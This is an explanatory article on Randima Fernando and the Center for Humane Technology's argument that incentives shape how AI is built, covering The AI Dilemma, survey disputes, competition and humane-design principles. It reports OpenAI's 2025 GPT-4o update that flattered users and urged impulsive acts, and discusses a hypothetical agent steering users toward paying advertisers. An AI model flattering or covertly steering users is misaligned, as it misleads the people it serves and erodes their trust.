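# Randima Fernando and the Center for Humane Technology's Critique of AI Incentives

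## Who Randima Fernando is and how his organization came to work on AI

Randima Fernando, who goes by Randy, is a computer scientist and nonprofit manager who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology (CHT) with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin in 2018. CHT is a US nonprofit that became known for criticizing social media and turned to artificial intelligence (AI) in 2023. Fernando argues that AI goes wrong mainly because of its makers' incentives, above all the pursuit of users' attention and the race between companies. Harris and Raskin are CHT's better-known co-founders. Fernando has made his own version of the argument mostly in interviews, several of them for audiences interested in meditation.

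### From graphics chips to classrooms

Fernando studied computer science and computer graphics at Cornell University and joined the chip company NVIDIA in 2002. He stayed seven years, managing software tools and writing or editing books for programmers who used NVIDIA's chips. The best known is *The Cg Tutorial* (2003), which he wrote with Mark Kilgard. It teaches a shading language, used to write the small programs that compute the color of each point on a screen. In *What Do We Mean by Humane Tech?*, a June 2026 episode of the Center for Humane Technology's podcast, Fernando describes the book as the first on such a language for the first graphics chip that outsiders could program.

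Graphics chips do the same arithmetic on thousands of pixels at once. Once programmers could write their own instructions for these chips, they could use them for any other work that can be split up this way. Training a neural network mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers, which can be split up the same way, so AI companies now buy these chips in enormous quantities.

Fernando left before that happened. By his account in Awakin's *Bringing the Future Close* (2026), notes from an August 15, 2026 interview, he was looking at nonprofit work by the age of 25. In 2007 he joined the board of the NVIDIA Foundation, the company's new charitable arm. He also volunteered for about two years with a project that taught mindfulness in schools, commuting from Santa Clara to Oakland. In 2009 he quit to do it full time. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told him he could come back if it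 did not work out.

The project became Mindful Schools, a nonprofit that trains teachers and children in paying attention and managing emotions. Fernando was its founding executive director for seven years. He said in the June 2026 episode that Mindful Schools trained nearly a million children and 20,000 teachers during his tenure, and Awakin's 2026 profile, *Designing Humane Technology*, gives the same figures. His official biography, the Center for Humane Technology's *Randima Fernando*, gives totals of millions of children and over 70,000 educators, but these cover the organization's work up to the present, including the years since he left in 2017.

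### The attention economy and *The Social Dilemma*

In 2015, Fernando met Harris, who had pushed for ethical design while working at Google. Two years later, he got in touch to ask what Harris was doing. Harris had just appeared on *60 Minutes* and, as Fernando recalled in the Mind & Life Podcast's *Humane Technology* (2022), said he badly needed help organizing the response. Fernando started as a volunteer, as he had at Mindful Schools, and the volunteering grew into a job. He was CHT's chief operating officer at first, then its executive director from July 2020 to July 2022. Raskin, the third founder, had invented infinite scroll, which keeps loading new material so that a reader never reaches the bottom of a page.

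CHT's first target was the attention economy, the business of capturing people's attention and selling it, mostly to advertisers. A social media company typically charges advertisers rather than users, and the more time people spend on its product, the more advertising it can sell. The company therefore tries to maximize engagement, which is measured use of the product, such as time spent, clicks or daily users.

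Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, described the effect in an early episode of the Center for Humane Technology (CHT)'s podcast, which CHT replayed in 2026. He noticed that YouTube's recommendations drifted toward extreme videos wherever a viewer started. He proposed other algorithms, and seven colleagues helped him with them. Each time, he said, managers replied that they cared about watch time and had no interest in trying new things. This is one former employee's account, but it illustrates CHT's objection to engagement, which is more to putting one measurement above everything else than to measuring use.

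The 2020 Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma* brought this argument to a mass audience. Harris was its leading figure, and the filmmakers dramatized recommendation algorithms as three men in a control room working on a teenager's phone. The film won an Emmy, and Fernando writes on his website that over 100 million people in 190 countries have seen it. It also drew lasting criticism. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who has written a book on the backlash against technology companies, objected that the film presents algorithms as the proven cause of social harms, when those harms have many causes and the research is inconclusive. She made this objection in an April 2023 Techdirt article, *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, which attacked CHT's next large production.

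### "The AI Dilemma"

That production was a talk. According to the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma*, people inside the AI industry came to CHT with their worries in the spring of 2023. Harris gives a slightly earlier date in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, where he says that he and Raskin interviewed the top 100 people in AI in January 2023, turned what they heard into a presentation, and gave it in New York, Washington and San Francisco. CHT published a recording dated March 9, 2023, which had 1.6 million YouTube views by May 11.

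In *The AI Dilemma*, Harris and Raskin told their audience that social media was humanity's "first contact" with AI. When someone scrolls through TikTok, a system predicts which video will keep that person scrolling. Harris and Raskin call this curation AI because it selects from what people have made. They said its engineers only wanted to maximize engagement, but the results included addiction, polarization, fake news and the sexualization of children. In their view, humanity lost this first encounter and has not repaired the damage because other parts of society came to depend on social media. They argued that a teenager without an account is shut out of social life, and that journalists and politicians cannot do their work anywhere else.

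The "second contact" is with creation AI, the generative models that produce text, images and voices. Harris and Raskin attributed the sudden speed of progress to the transformer, a neural network design from 2017. It lets researchers treat almost anything, including images, sound and brain scans, as a language whose next piece a machine can learn to predict, so an advance in one field carries over to the others. They showed one program that could continue speaking in a person's voice after hearing three seconds of it, and another that found a security hole in an email server's code and wrote the software to exploit it. They concluded that society should act before generative AI becomes as entangled as social media already is.

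The comparison is about causes. A recommendation system and a chatbot are very different machines, but Harris and Raskin expected the race between the companies that build them to carry over from one to the other.

### The survey figure and the critics

Harris and Raskin opened by saying that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that humans will go extinct because they cannot control AI. They likened this to boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it give it a 10% chance of crashing. The Center for Humane Technology's notes to the podcast version, *The AI Dilemma* (2023), list the statistic as the first takeaway. This is odd, because Harris and Raskin also told the audience that they had not come to talk about an "AGI apocalypse", in which an AI smarter than people destroys them.

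The number comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. AI Impacts, a research group that collects forecasts about AI, wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at two large machine learning conferences, and 738 of them (17%) answered at least part of the survey. It asked a random subset how likely it is that human inability to control advanced AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%. Weiss-Blatt found 162 answers to this question in the data, and she cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's count of 81 people who put the chance at 10% or higher.

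So "half" is correct for those who answered, but "AI researchers" is too broad a description of them, and "go extinct" leaves out the second part of the question, which covers futures where people survive but permanently lose control of their fate. Harris and Raskin also used the more alarming of two results. AI Impacts asked another random subset about extinction or disempowerment from AI by any route. The median there was 5%, so fewer than half would have answered 10% or more, even though the outcome cannot be less likely by any route than by one particular route. AI Impacts suggests that the difference could be noise, or that a more specific story simply feels more probable.

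Some of the criticism goes too far, though. Upcarta's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* divides the 162 answers by everyone AI Impacts contacted to get a response rate of 4 percent, and The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* makes a similar calculation. But most of the other respondents were never shown the question, because it was assigned at random. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explained the random assignment in her *FAQ* (2025), mainly in relation to the next edition. With a random sample of 162, the margin of error for the views of all 738 respondents is about eight percentage points. On a broader question about the long-run effect of advanced AI, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, with human extinction as the example.

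The harder problem is the 83% who never replied. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also reports that AI Impacts, which ran the survey, took money from effective altruism funds, part of a philanthropic movement long concerned about extinction, and that some researchers think this may have influenced the framing. AI Impacts answers that its invitations do not mention risk, and that in 2023 respondents who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that in the 2023 survey, which was much larger, between 38% and 51% of 2,778 researchers, depending on the wording, saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. Harris and Raskin's figure is therefore at the top of the range that later work supports. Estimates of this size have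 since become common among prominent people in the field. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), for example, quotes 10% to 20% from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton.

CHT has said little in its own defense. When the journalist Kara Swisher told Harris that the figure came from about 150 answers to one question in a survey without peer review, he replied, according to The Daily Beast, "Don't trust one survey." The Daily Beast adds that he relied on the same survey in a *New York Times* essay weeks later, which would be damning, but the essay seems to have come first. Weiss-Blatt was already criticizing it in April, while CHT's *Feed Drop* (2023) presents the Swisher interview as recent on June 2. CHT's *AI Myths and Misconceptions* (2023), a follow-up to the talk, responds to five objections, such as the fear of falling behind China, but doesn't address the survey. A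 sound version of the claim was available as early as that March, when the presenter Lester Holt, in an NBC interview transcribed in *Video Link*, summarized the survey Raskin had cited as showing that nearly half of the researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome like human extinction.

Critics also objected to the talk's tone. Harris and Raskin named the new models after the golem, the clay figure of Jewish folklore that comes to life, and Weiss-Blatt complained that such images make the machines seem more capable than they are. She also thought that talk of extinction distracts from real problems such as deepfakes and security risks. This criticism fits the opening of the talk much better than the rest, where cloned voices and software exploits were among the main examples. The Connector's *is the ai wolf really at the door* compared the presentation to a "policy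 panic attack".

The same dispute returned with *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell. Rotten Tomatoes lists its theatrical release date as March 27, 2026. Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* describes the film as divided between believers, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, and critics such as Harris. Harris said he hoped the film would do for AI what *The Social Dilemma* had done for social media. Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026) quoted that hope as a warning sign.

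### Fernando's part in the turn to AI

Fernando had little visible role in any of this. Harris and Raskin gave the talk and the television interview and wrote the essay. CHT's notes on the talk do not mention him, and his official biography lists no AI project. There is no record of whether he joined the interviews with AI insiders or helped choose the survey figure. He had stepped down as executive director eight months before the talk. In August 2026 he told Awakin that he had wanted to leave such roles, partly because managers often cannot say openly what they know, and that he now does individual work.

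Most of the evidence that Fernando did take part comes from Raskin. When Raskin introduced him in June 2026, he said Fernando had been "behind the scenes" at every major moment on the path from social media to AI, including both documentaries. He also said Fernando had been codifying the principles of humane technology, which CHT now teaches in a course. Raskin was paying tribute to a friend on the organization's own podcast, and apart from the principles he named no specific work.

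Fernando's own views from before the talk are better documented. In an interview with the Mind & Life Podcast, recorded in September 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, he pointed to programs that generate images from a typed description and others that write poetry and computer code. He named two dangerous thresholds: the point where technology exceeds human capability, which threatens people's jobs and sense of purpose, and the point where it exceeds human vulnerability and turns human nature against itself. He said technology had crossed both, and that the damage from the second, which he saw above all in social media, was making the first harder to deal with. He had therefore connected generative AI to CHT's older argument before the industry insiders approached the organization. Six months after the interview, Harris and Raskin's two contacts followed much the same division, though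 this doesn't show that Fernando was its source, since the three had worked together for years and shared a vocabulary.

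## The argument that incentives decide how AI is built and deployed

Fernando has given this argument in pieces, mostly in interviews since 2022. Put together, it has four premises:

1. Conditions shape products more than bad people do.
2. Engagement records what people cannot help doing, which is often different from what they want.
3. Competition forces every company to follow the one that finds a harmful advantage.
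4. Harm outruns repair, because technology moves faster than rules and other people pay most of the costs.

If all four are true, good intentions inside AI companies will not be enough, and someone has to change the incentives.

### Conditions and choices

Fernando starts from dependent co-arising, the Buddhist teaching that things arise from conditions and last only while those conditions last. In an interview with Lion's Roar, a Buddhist magazine, he gave the example of a candle, which needs a spark, fuel and oxygen and goes out when one of them runs out. The interview is undated, but he mentions six years at CHT and calls GPT-4 the best chatbot available, so it is probably from 2023.

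He had applied the idea to technology in his 2022 interview with the Mind & Life Podcast. Family, colleagues and common assumptions, such as that growth is good, shape the minds of people who build technology. Those people then decide what their company aims for, how it measures success and which options users see first, last or never. Billions of people choose from the options they see. Their habits change society, which shapes the next people to build technology. Fernando concludes that technology is never neutral.

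He uses *Leverage Points*, an essay by the systems thinker Donella Meadows, to find places to intervene in this loop. Meadows ranked the ways to change a system by their power. Adjusting a number, such as the size of a fine, is among the weakest. Changing the rules is more powerful, and changing the goals is more powerful still. Changing the paradigm, the shared assumptions that the goals come from, is close to the top. Fernando told Lion's Roar that the dominant economic paradigm is that growth is good and resources are there for people to extract.

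Fernando's remarks in August 2026 count against this premise. He told Awakin that people at Facebook had repeatedly raised problems with top executives, who chose to leave them alone. He said that incentives lock people into bad decisions, but that some of Facebook's were "just bad choices" it could have avoided without losing much revenue. If so, revenue does not explain those choices, and another person in the same job might have chosen differently.

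Fernando replied that conditions also produce the state of mind in which someone makes a terrible choice. That may be true, but if "conditions" covers everything that ever influenced a person, no decision could count as evidence against the premise. He gave a better answer in the same conversation when he said companies are content to pay a few billion dollars in fines. If ignoring a harm costs a company very little, even a small loss of revenue is a reason not to fix it.

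Facebook is also an awkward example because of who controls it. In 2022 Fernando explained that chief executives answer to boards, and boards to shareholders who want the stock price to rise. But Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, Facebook's parent company, so other shareholders cannot remove him for giving up some revenue. The premise works better if it claims that incentives make some decisions much more likely, but that a powerful individual can still resist them.

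Fernando also uses incentives to make predictions, as he and CHT recommended in the May 2025 essay *Can AI Suffer?*. In *Personifying AI Harms People and Protects Companies*, a Tech Policy Press article, Fernando (2026) predicts that AI companies will be increasingly tempted to blur the question of whether their products are conscious. Users grow attached to a product that seems alive, and if AI systems ever gained rights, those rights could shield their makers from liability. He grants that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, words its own research on the subject carefully.

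Some incentives push the other way, though. A company that convinced regulators its model could suffer might lose the freedom to retrain or delete it. Fernando said in the Center for Humane Technology's June 2026 episode that looking at the whole system shows which side will win "almost all the time". That seems too confident, because even after listing a company's incentives, someone still has to judge how strong each one is.

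### What engagement measures

In *A Supercomputer Pointed At Your Brain*, a conversation from about 2023 with the teacher Thomas Hübl, Fernando argues that clicks don't show what people want, although technology companies often cite them as proof. He gives the example of drivers who look at a car crash as they pass. They look because danger matters for survival, and this doesn't show what kind of world they want. An AI watching them, however, might conclude that people love crashes and should have more of them. Fernando calls the content of social media feeds "metaphorical car crashes". He says a wiser tool would ask people what they intend to do, but they would then spend less time on the site, and the company would earn less.

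One could object that people choose these products. The legal scholar Guadamuz (2026), in *Are we really living through a technology backlash?*, rejects the idea that companies are pushing AI on a public that does not want it. He says people show what they want by what they use, and that no amount of publicity will make them adopt something without real demand. He was not answering Fernando, and both could be right, since a person can open an app by choice and stay an hour longer than intended. Still, Fernando needs a way to learn what people want without relying on clicks. Otherwise a critic could call any popular product a compulsion. Asking users later whether they are glad they spent the time would be a start.

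The analogy may not carry over to chatbots. A feed uses people's behavior to predict what they want, while a chatbot's user types in a request, which is close to what Fernando asked for. Subscribers also pay the same fee however long they talk, and longer conversations raise the company's computing costs. These differences should weaken the incentive to hold users' attention.

A similar problem can arise anyway. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version was strikingly sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

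The cause was in the training, where developers score a model's answers and adjust the model to give more answers like the ones that scored well. OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's admission that the changes weakened its primary signal. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. But users liked it in A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on real users, and OpenAI went ahead with the release. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

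ChatGPT carried no advertising at the time, so the sale of attention cannot have been the cause. A thumbs-up is also a deliberate judgment, unlike a glance at a car crash. The episode therefore does more than confirm Fernando's premise, because training hard on quick approval produced a worse product even though users meant what they said. It also shows a limit to his pessimism, since OpenAI reversed course within days once users complained. However, crude flattery is easy to notice, and a subtler kind might have passed the same tests and stayed in the product.

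OpenAI has since introduced advertising in ChatGPT, starting in February 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that ad revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by August 31, and described advertising as one source of income alongside subscriptions, business products and fees from developers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported more than 100,000 advertisers by October. In early December, the company's finance chief said the annual rate was $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holiday period, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The higher figure follows the Cyber Monday shopping spike and may not last.

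OpenAI keeps the selection of ads separate from the system that writes the answers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the ad system turns the conversation into search queries and numerical representations, looks for matching ads, and uses a language model to interpret the chat and nominate candidates. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, adds that the ad system follows the user's intent over several messages and runs auctions. The separation makes it harder for advertisers to influence the answers, but OpenAI still has an incentive to prolong conversations, because longer ones give it more chances to show ads and more information about what the user might buy.

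In June 2026 Fernando moved the argument from attention to intentions. Companies are building agents, AI systems that act on a person's behalf, and he said they all compete to be the one people go to with their plans. In the same episode, Raskin called the result the most powerful persuasion machine ever seen. OpenAI makes a milder version of the point when it tells advertisers that ChatGPT is a place "where decisions take shape". Competition for trust should also restrain companies, because people will drop an agent if they notice it serves them badly. But this can be hard to notice, since someone who asks an agent for a hotel rarely sees the hotels it left out.

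### The multipolar trap

In a multipolar trap, each competitor must do something harmful because whoever abstains loses to those who do it. Fernando also calls this a race to the bottom. Suppose two AI companies, A and B, can each test a new model for six months or release it now. The invented numbers below show each company's profit, with A's first.

| | B tests | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
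| **A releases now** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B tests, A earns 4 by releasing and 3 by testing. If B releases, A earns 1 by releasing and nothing by testing. A does better by releasing in both cases, and so does B. So both release and earn 1 each, although they would each earn 3 if both tested. The table leaves out the externality, which is the harm to everyone else.

Now suppose that a company must pay 2 whenever it releases an untested model. If A releases, it gets 2 when B tests and −1 when B releases. If A tests, it still gets 3 and 0, so testing is better either way. Fernando therefore favors remedies, such as liability, that make companies pay for the harm they cause.

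His usual example is short video. TikTok succeeded with clips of about 15 seconds, which ended before viewers could decide whether to keep watching. Instagram then launched Reels and YouTube launched Shorts. Fernando said in 2022 that many employees at these companies agreed that the race was harmful but could not stop it. The example is good evidence that the companies copied TikTok but weaker evidence that they had to, because the big rivals all followed and nobody knows how much they would have lost by abstaining.

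Harris and Raskin describe a harsher version in the Center for Humane Technology's *Ask Us Anything 2025* (2025). They say AI companies want dominance more than profit. An impressive model attracts users, and user numbers attract investors. The users supply training data and the investors pay for chips and researchers, which all go into the next model. They argue that a chief executive who expects the loser of this race to live under the winner's power will accept lawsuits and social damage. CHT takes a similar position as an organization in *The Issues*. If Harris and Raskin are right, the 0 in the table should be a far lower number, such as −100, and a penalty of 2 would not change a company's decision. Fernando's hope of fixing the race through prices therefore depends on companies caring more about money than his co-founders think.

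Anthropic's treatment of Claude Mythos Preview is a useful test of this argument. In April 2026 the company gave the model only to selected organizations because of its hacking ability, and they used it to secure their software through Project Glasswing. In June Fernando praised the decision for putting defense before offense, and added that rivals and open-source models would catch up. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. The announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model.

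Anthropic did restrict the model, so the strict form of the premise, that abstaining is impossible, is wrong. But Anthropic may have risked little by waiting two months. A June 2026 review by the research group Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found the model about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. The June release doesn't prove that Anthropic gave in to competition, either, because Fernando recommends giving defenders a head start and widening access later. A harder test of the premise would be whether a company holds back a model when its rivals have equally capable ones.

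### Speed, costs and the jobs forecast

Fernando often quotes the biologist E. O. Wilson, who said that humanity has "paleolithic emotions, medieval institutions, and God-like technology". In 2022 Fernando illustrated the point about technology with computer chips, which he said double in power every 18 months and have improved about a trillionfold since the 1960s. Doubling every 18 months for 60 years does give about a trillionfold increase, but the two-year doubling more often cited for the number of transistors on a chip gives about a billionfold increase.

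Slow rulemaking matters more when companies don't bear the harm they cause. Fernando says the harms go onto "society's balance sheet" and fall mostly on people with little power, including children and those not yet born. He told Awakin in August 2026 that some harms are also hard to undo. For example, defenders take much longer to fix a software flaw than attackers take to exploit it. And if technology damages sense-making, people's ability to work out what is true and what to do, it weakens the ability they need to repair the damage.

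The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree about the speed. They expect AI's effects to spread over decades, because organizations change slowly even when the technology changes quickly, and this would give institutions time to adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and argue that people can keep control of it without drastic policies.

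Fernando's forecast about jobs is the clearest test of which view is right. He told Lion's Roar in about 2023 that AI would displace hundreds of millions of people "over the next few years", and that no one had explained why it wouldn't. The world has roughly 3.5 billion workers, so displacing even 200 million would affect more than one in twenty. About three years later, displacement on that scale has not happened.

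There is more evidence for smaller effects. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, an August 2025 paper by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, used US payroll records to study workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment in this group had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, while employment among older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. That October, the Budget Lab at Yale found no discernible disruption in the US labor market as a whole since the release of ChatGPT. Fernando seems to have been right that the pressure would begin with educated office workers and programmers, but far too early in expecting it to be large.

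He also complained, fairly, that chief executives talk about the jobs AI will create and never about the net result. His own figure is not a net result either, because it counts people displaced and leaves out those who find other work. Since he is the one predicting an upheaval, he has the burden of showing that it is coming.

### Whether feeds divide people

Fernando's best-known example of harm that grows faster than it can be repaired is political division. In 2022 he cited a study by the group More in Common, which found that people who had shared political content on social media misjudged their opponents' views 1.6 times as much as others did. This is a correlation, and it may arise because strong partisans share more political content. Two large experiments offer better evidence, though at first sight they disagree.

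For a 2023 paper in *Science*, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to study 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users during the 2020 US election. For three months, they showed a random group posts in chronological order instead of the order chosen by the algorithm. This group spent much less time on the platforms, which supports Fernando's claim that the algorithms are good at holding attention. But their political attitudes, including their hostility toward the other party, did not change measurably. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues later pointed out that Meta had taken emergency measures against misinformation during the study, so the algorithm used for comparison was probably showing less misinformation than usual.

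Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reported an experiment with a different design in 2025, also in *Science*. They recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 campaign to install a browser extension. For ten days, the extension moved posts up or down the feed if a language model identified them as hostile toward the other party or contemptuous of democracy. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. The researchers compared this effect to roughly three years of change in feelings toward the other party in the United States.

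The results are compatible because the treatments were so different. A chronological feed removes the algorithm's choices but does not target hostile posts, and in the Meta study it showed people more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. The X experiment changed only how much hostile material people saw. Together, the studies suggest that what a feed promotes can slightly affect hostility, and that switching off the algorithm is a poor remedy. Neither could test Fernando's larger claim, that politicians and journalists become more divisive because outrage gets clicks, since everyone outside the studies kept using the ordinary feed.

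Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, has a more general complaint. In a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, he coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's boasts about its own power and presents them as dangers. *The Social Dilemma* was one of his examples. The charge fits some of what Fernando says. He describes social media as a "supercomputer pointed at the brain" that even advanced meditators can hardly resist, a claim that would also help sell advertising. The jobs forecast likewise assumed that employers would adopt AI about as fast as its makers hoped.

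It does less damage to the argument about incentives. A company can chase engagement and copy its rivals' worst ideas whether or not its products control anyone's mind. But Fernando's claim that harm will happen faster than it can be repaired also depends on how powerful the technology is and how fast it spreads.

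## The seven principles of humane technology applied to AI

Fernando uses incentives to explain why AI products go wrong. To show designers what a better product would look like, CHT offers seven principles of humane technology, its term for technology that serves people's considered interests and protects the systems they depend on. Fernando codified the principles, and CHT first taught a version of them in an online course.

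### The Foundations course

CHT launched the course, Foundations of Humane Technology, in March 2022, when Fernando was executive director. He introduced it in CHT's *What Is Humane Technology?*, a bonus podcast episode dated April 7, 2022. The course is free and meant for anyone whose job shapes technology, with or without technical training. It has eight modules of about an hour each. Mozilla, a partner in the project, also mentions exercises, optional video calls and a credential for those who finish.

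The principles were meant to change the paradigm, which is near the top of Meadows's ranking of ways to change a system. Designers should respect users' vulnerabilities instead of giving users what they want. They should make products that absorb the costs of their worst harms, instead of remarking that every technology has pros and cons, and aim for shared understanding rather than ever more personalization.

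The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) says its course, *Foundations of Humane Technology*, has had over 17,000 participants from more than 130 countries, including employees of Meta, Apple, Google and TikTok. It also says that 99% of graduates recommend the course, although people who dislike a free course tend to quit before graduating. The course page includes praise from technology founders but no example of a product that a participant changed. Fernando's own argument suggests that such examples would be rare. Chaslot had willing colleagues at YouTube and still made no progress. A course can produce more engineers like them, but it doesn't change their managers' incentives. CHT has paused the course while it writes a second version.

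### From six tenets to seven principles

The course had six tenets when the Center for Humane Technology announced it. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Foundations of Humane Technology* lists some of the topics: respecting human nature, minimizing harmful consequences, centering values, and supporting fairness and justice. In an interview with Lion's Roar, probably from 2023, Fernando went through a similar list, mostly as questions. He asked what thriving is and how designers can keep their metrics from overriding their values, bring the costs of harm back onto the balance sheet, work with human nature, make the world fairer, and create shared understanding. He ended by saying that aligning both technology and the systems around it would require matching power with responsibility.

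Fernando and Raskin presented seven principles on CHT's podcast on June 4, 2026. Systems thinking, the background to the earlier list, became the first principle. Minimizing harm became protecting the systems everyone depends on, which covers democratic institutions and ecosystems as well as a product's users. The question about values merged with the point that technology isn't neutral. Fairness no longer had its own principle, though CHT still includes in its definition of thriving that one group should not flourish through hidden harm to another. The new list has no counterpart to Fernando's earlier question about how to include the voices of people who experience harm.

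The first three columns below condense the definitions in the Center for Humane Technology's *What We Do*. The last applies them to AI.

| Principle | Rules out | Asks for | An AI product breaks it if... |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think in systems | Judging a product by one number | Attention to incentives, feedback loops and unstated assumptions | its developer looks only at user ratings |
| Protect the systems we depend on | Using up attention, trust or natural resources faster than they recover | Dealing with harm before society pays for it | it makes so much fake video that real footage stops counting as proof |
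| Design for genuine thriving | Treating engagement as a substitute for well-being | A carefully worked-out definition of thriving that guides the design | it writes students' essays and leaves them worse at writing |
| Technology is never neutral | Claiming that a product has no values built in | Stating those values and measuring what matters | its maker writes its instructions but disowns its answers |
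| Match power with responsibility | Power without accountability, and powerful tools without guardrails | Broad access without catastrophic misuse, and oversight that keeps up | it can break into hospital networks and its maker bears none of the cost |
| Respect human psychology | Designs that exploit weak spots, even unintentionally | Treating human limits as a design constraint | it agrees with whatever its user says |
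| Unlock shared understanding | Leaving people without enough common ground to act | Tools that help people disagree constructively | it tells each political camp a different story |

Fernando's test for the second principle is whether a product extracts something faster than that thing can regenerate. Competition and technology speed up extraction, while natural recovery and rules work against it, and he says most inventive effort goes into extraction. The test works well for Raskin's example of overfishing because biologists can estimate how many fish there are and how fast they breed. The test is closer to a metaphor when applied to trust or attention, because nobody has a comparable measure for either.

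The seventh principle has the best working example. In an old podcast clip, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, described how the government used a website called Pol.is in 2015, when Uber's arrival set off protests. Drivers, passengers and others posted short statements, and the site highlighted those that opposing groups accepted. One was that surge pricing is fine as long as it doesn't undercut the taxi meters. Tang said most people agreed on most points.

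### The 5% claim and the corrections

To illustrate the fourth principle, Fernando said that AI companies talk a great deal about safety but give it "something like 5%" of their headcount. He named no source. In a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) had made the same complaint with her own rough estimate. According to a summary on the site Mentat, she counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at four AI companies, or 3.4%. The number of safety staff ranged from two or three at xAI to about 200 at OpenAI.

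So Fernando's figure is about right, if slightly favorable to the companies. The picture for computing power is similar. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the public should be able to see how AI companies allocate it. The company estimated that safety took about 6% of its own research computing in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Still, a low percentage is weak evidence of a company's values. Hiring a thousand salespeople would lower a company's safety share even if it kept every safety researcher, and nobody has established what share would be enough.

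The Center for Humane Technology's *What Do We Mean by Human Tech?* (2026) includes four corrections to the episode, all to statements by Raskin. One corrects the name of a guest's organization, and another corrects the academic field that E. O. Wilson founded. A third clarifies that Spain and Denmark had only proposed to ban social media for teenagers. The most important concerns Raskin's claim that chatbots are better than any human at talking people out of conspiracy theories. The study behind the claim found chatbots very slightly more persuasive than human experts, which is a much weaker basis for his warning about persuasion machines.

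### An agent orders dinner

Raskin also proposed a test case in which a user asks an AI agent for food. The agent could steer the user toward whoever paid for advertising, match the request as closely as possible, or ask what the user really wants. Someone who asks for fast food may want a proper meal with friends, and Raskin said that designing for thriving means helping the user work this out.

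Suppose a user asks an AI agent for a burger, and a pizza chain pays the agent's maker for every customer. In terms of systems thinking, the problem starts with that payment, because the maker earns more if the agent steers the user toward pizza. Steering also breaks the second principle, because it uses up trust that all agents need, and it serves the user's thriving only by luck. Under the fourth, the maker can't claim that the agent merely passes on offers, since the maker decided which offers to include. Under the fifth, the maker should pay if the agent changes the order and the user has an allergic reaction. The sixth forbids saving the pitch for late evenings, when the agent has learned that this user agrees to anything. The seventh matters little here, but it would matter if agents chose people's news the same way.

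That is a strong case against steering, but an ordinary rule against hidden advertising would also forbid it. Choosing between obeying and asking is harder. The user asked for a burger, and it is fair to question whether a software company should suggest that dinner with friends would be better.

CHT is open to this charge of paternalism because it tells designers to define thriving and then build to that definition. In June, Fernando approvingly quoted the designer Maria Giudice: "Design is not democratic. It's selective." He had told Lion's Roar that Buddhism has very good answers about what thriving is. Many users would not accept those answers. *Toward Humanity-Centered Design without Hubris* (2024), which counts CHT as part of the humanity-centered design movement, presents five principles from the design writer Don Norman, including designing with the community as much as possible.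 CHT's list has had nothing similar since the question about the voices of harmed people was removed.

Fernando can answer that the user should supply the standard. In the same Lion's Roar interview, he spoke of helping people act on their deeper intentions. An agent could ask once whether the user wants suggestions, remember the answer and carry out clear orders without argument. That would be less intrusive than an agent that works for advertisers. The wording matters, though, because "Do you really want fast food?" already contains a judgment. In August 2026, Fernando gave Awakin a more modest account of a good future: food, shelter, medicine, a reasonable education, an old age without exploitation and schools without sexualized deepfakes. Few people would find that paternalistic, but it doesn't help an agent decide whether to question a fast-food order.

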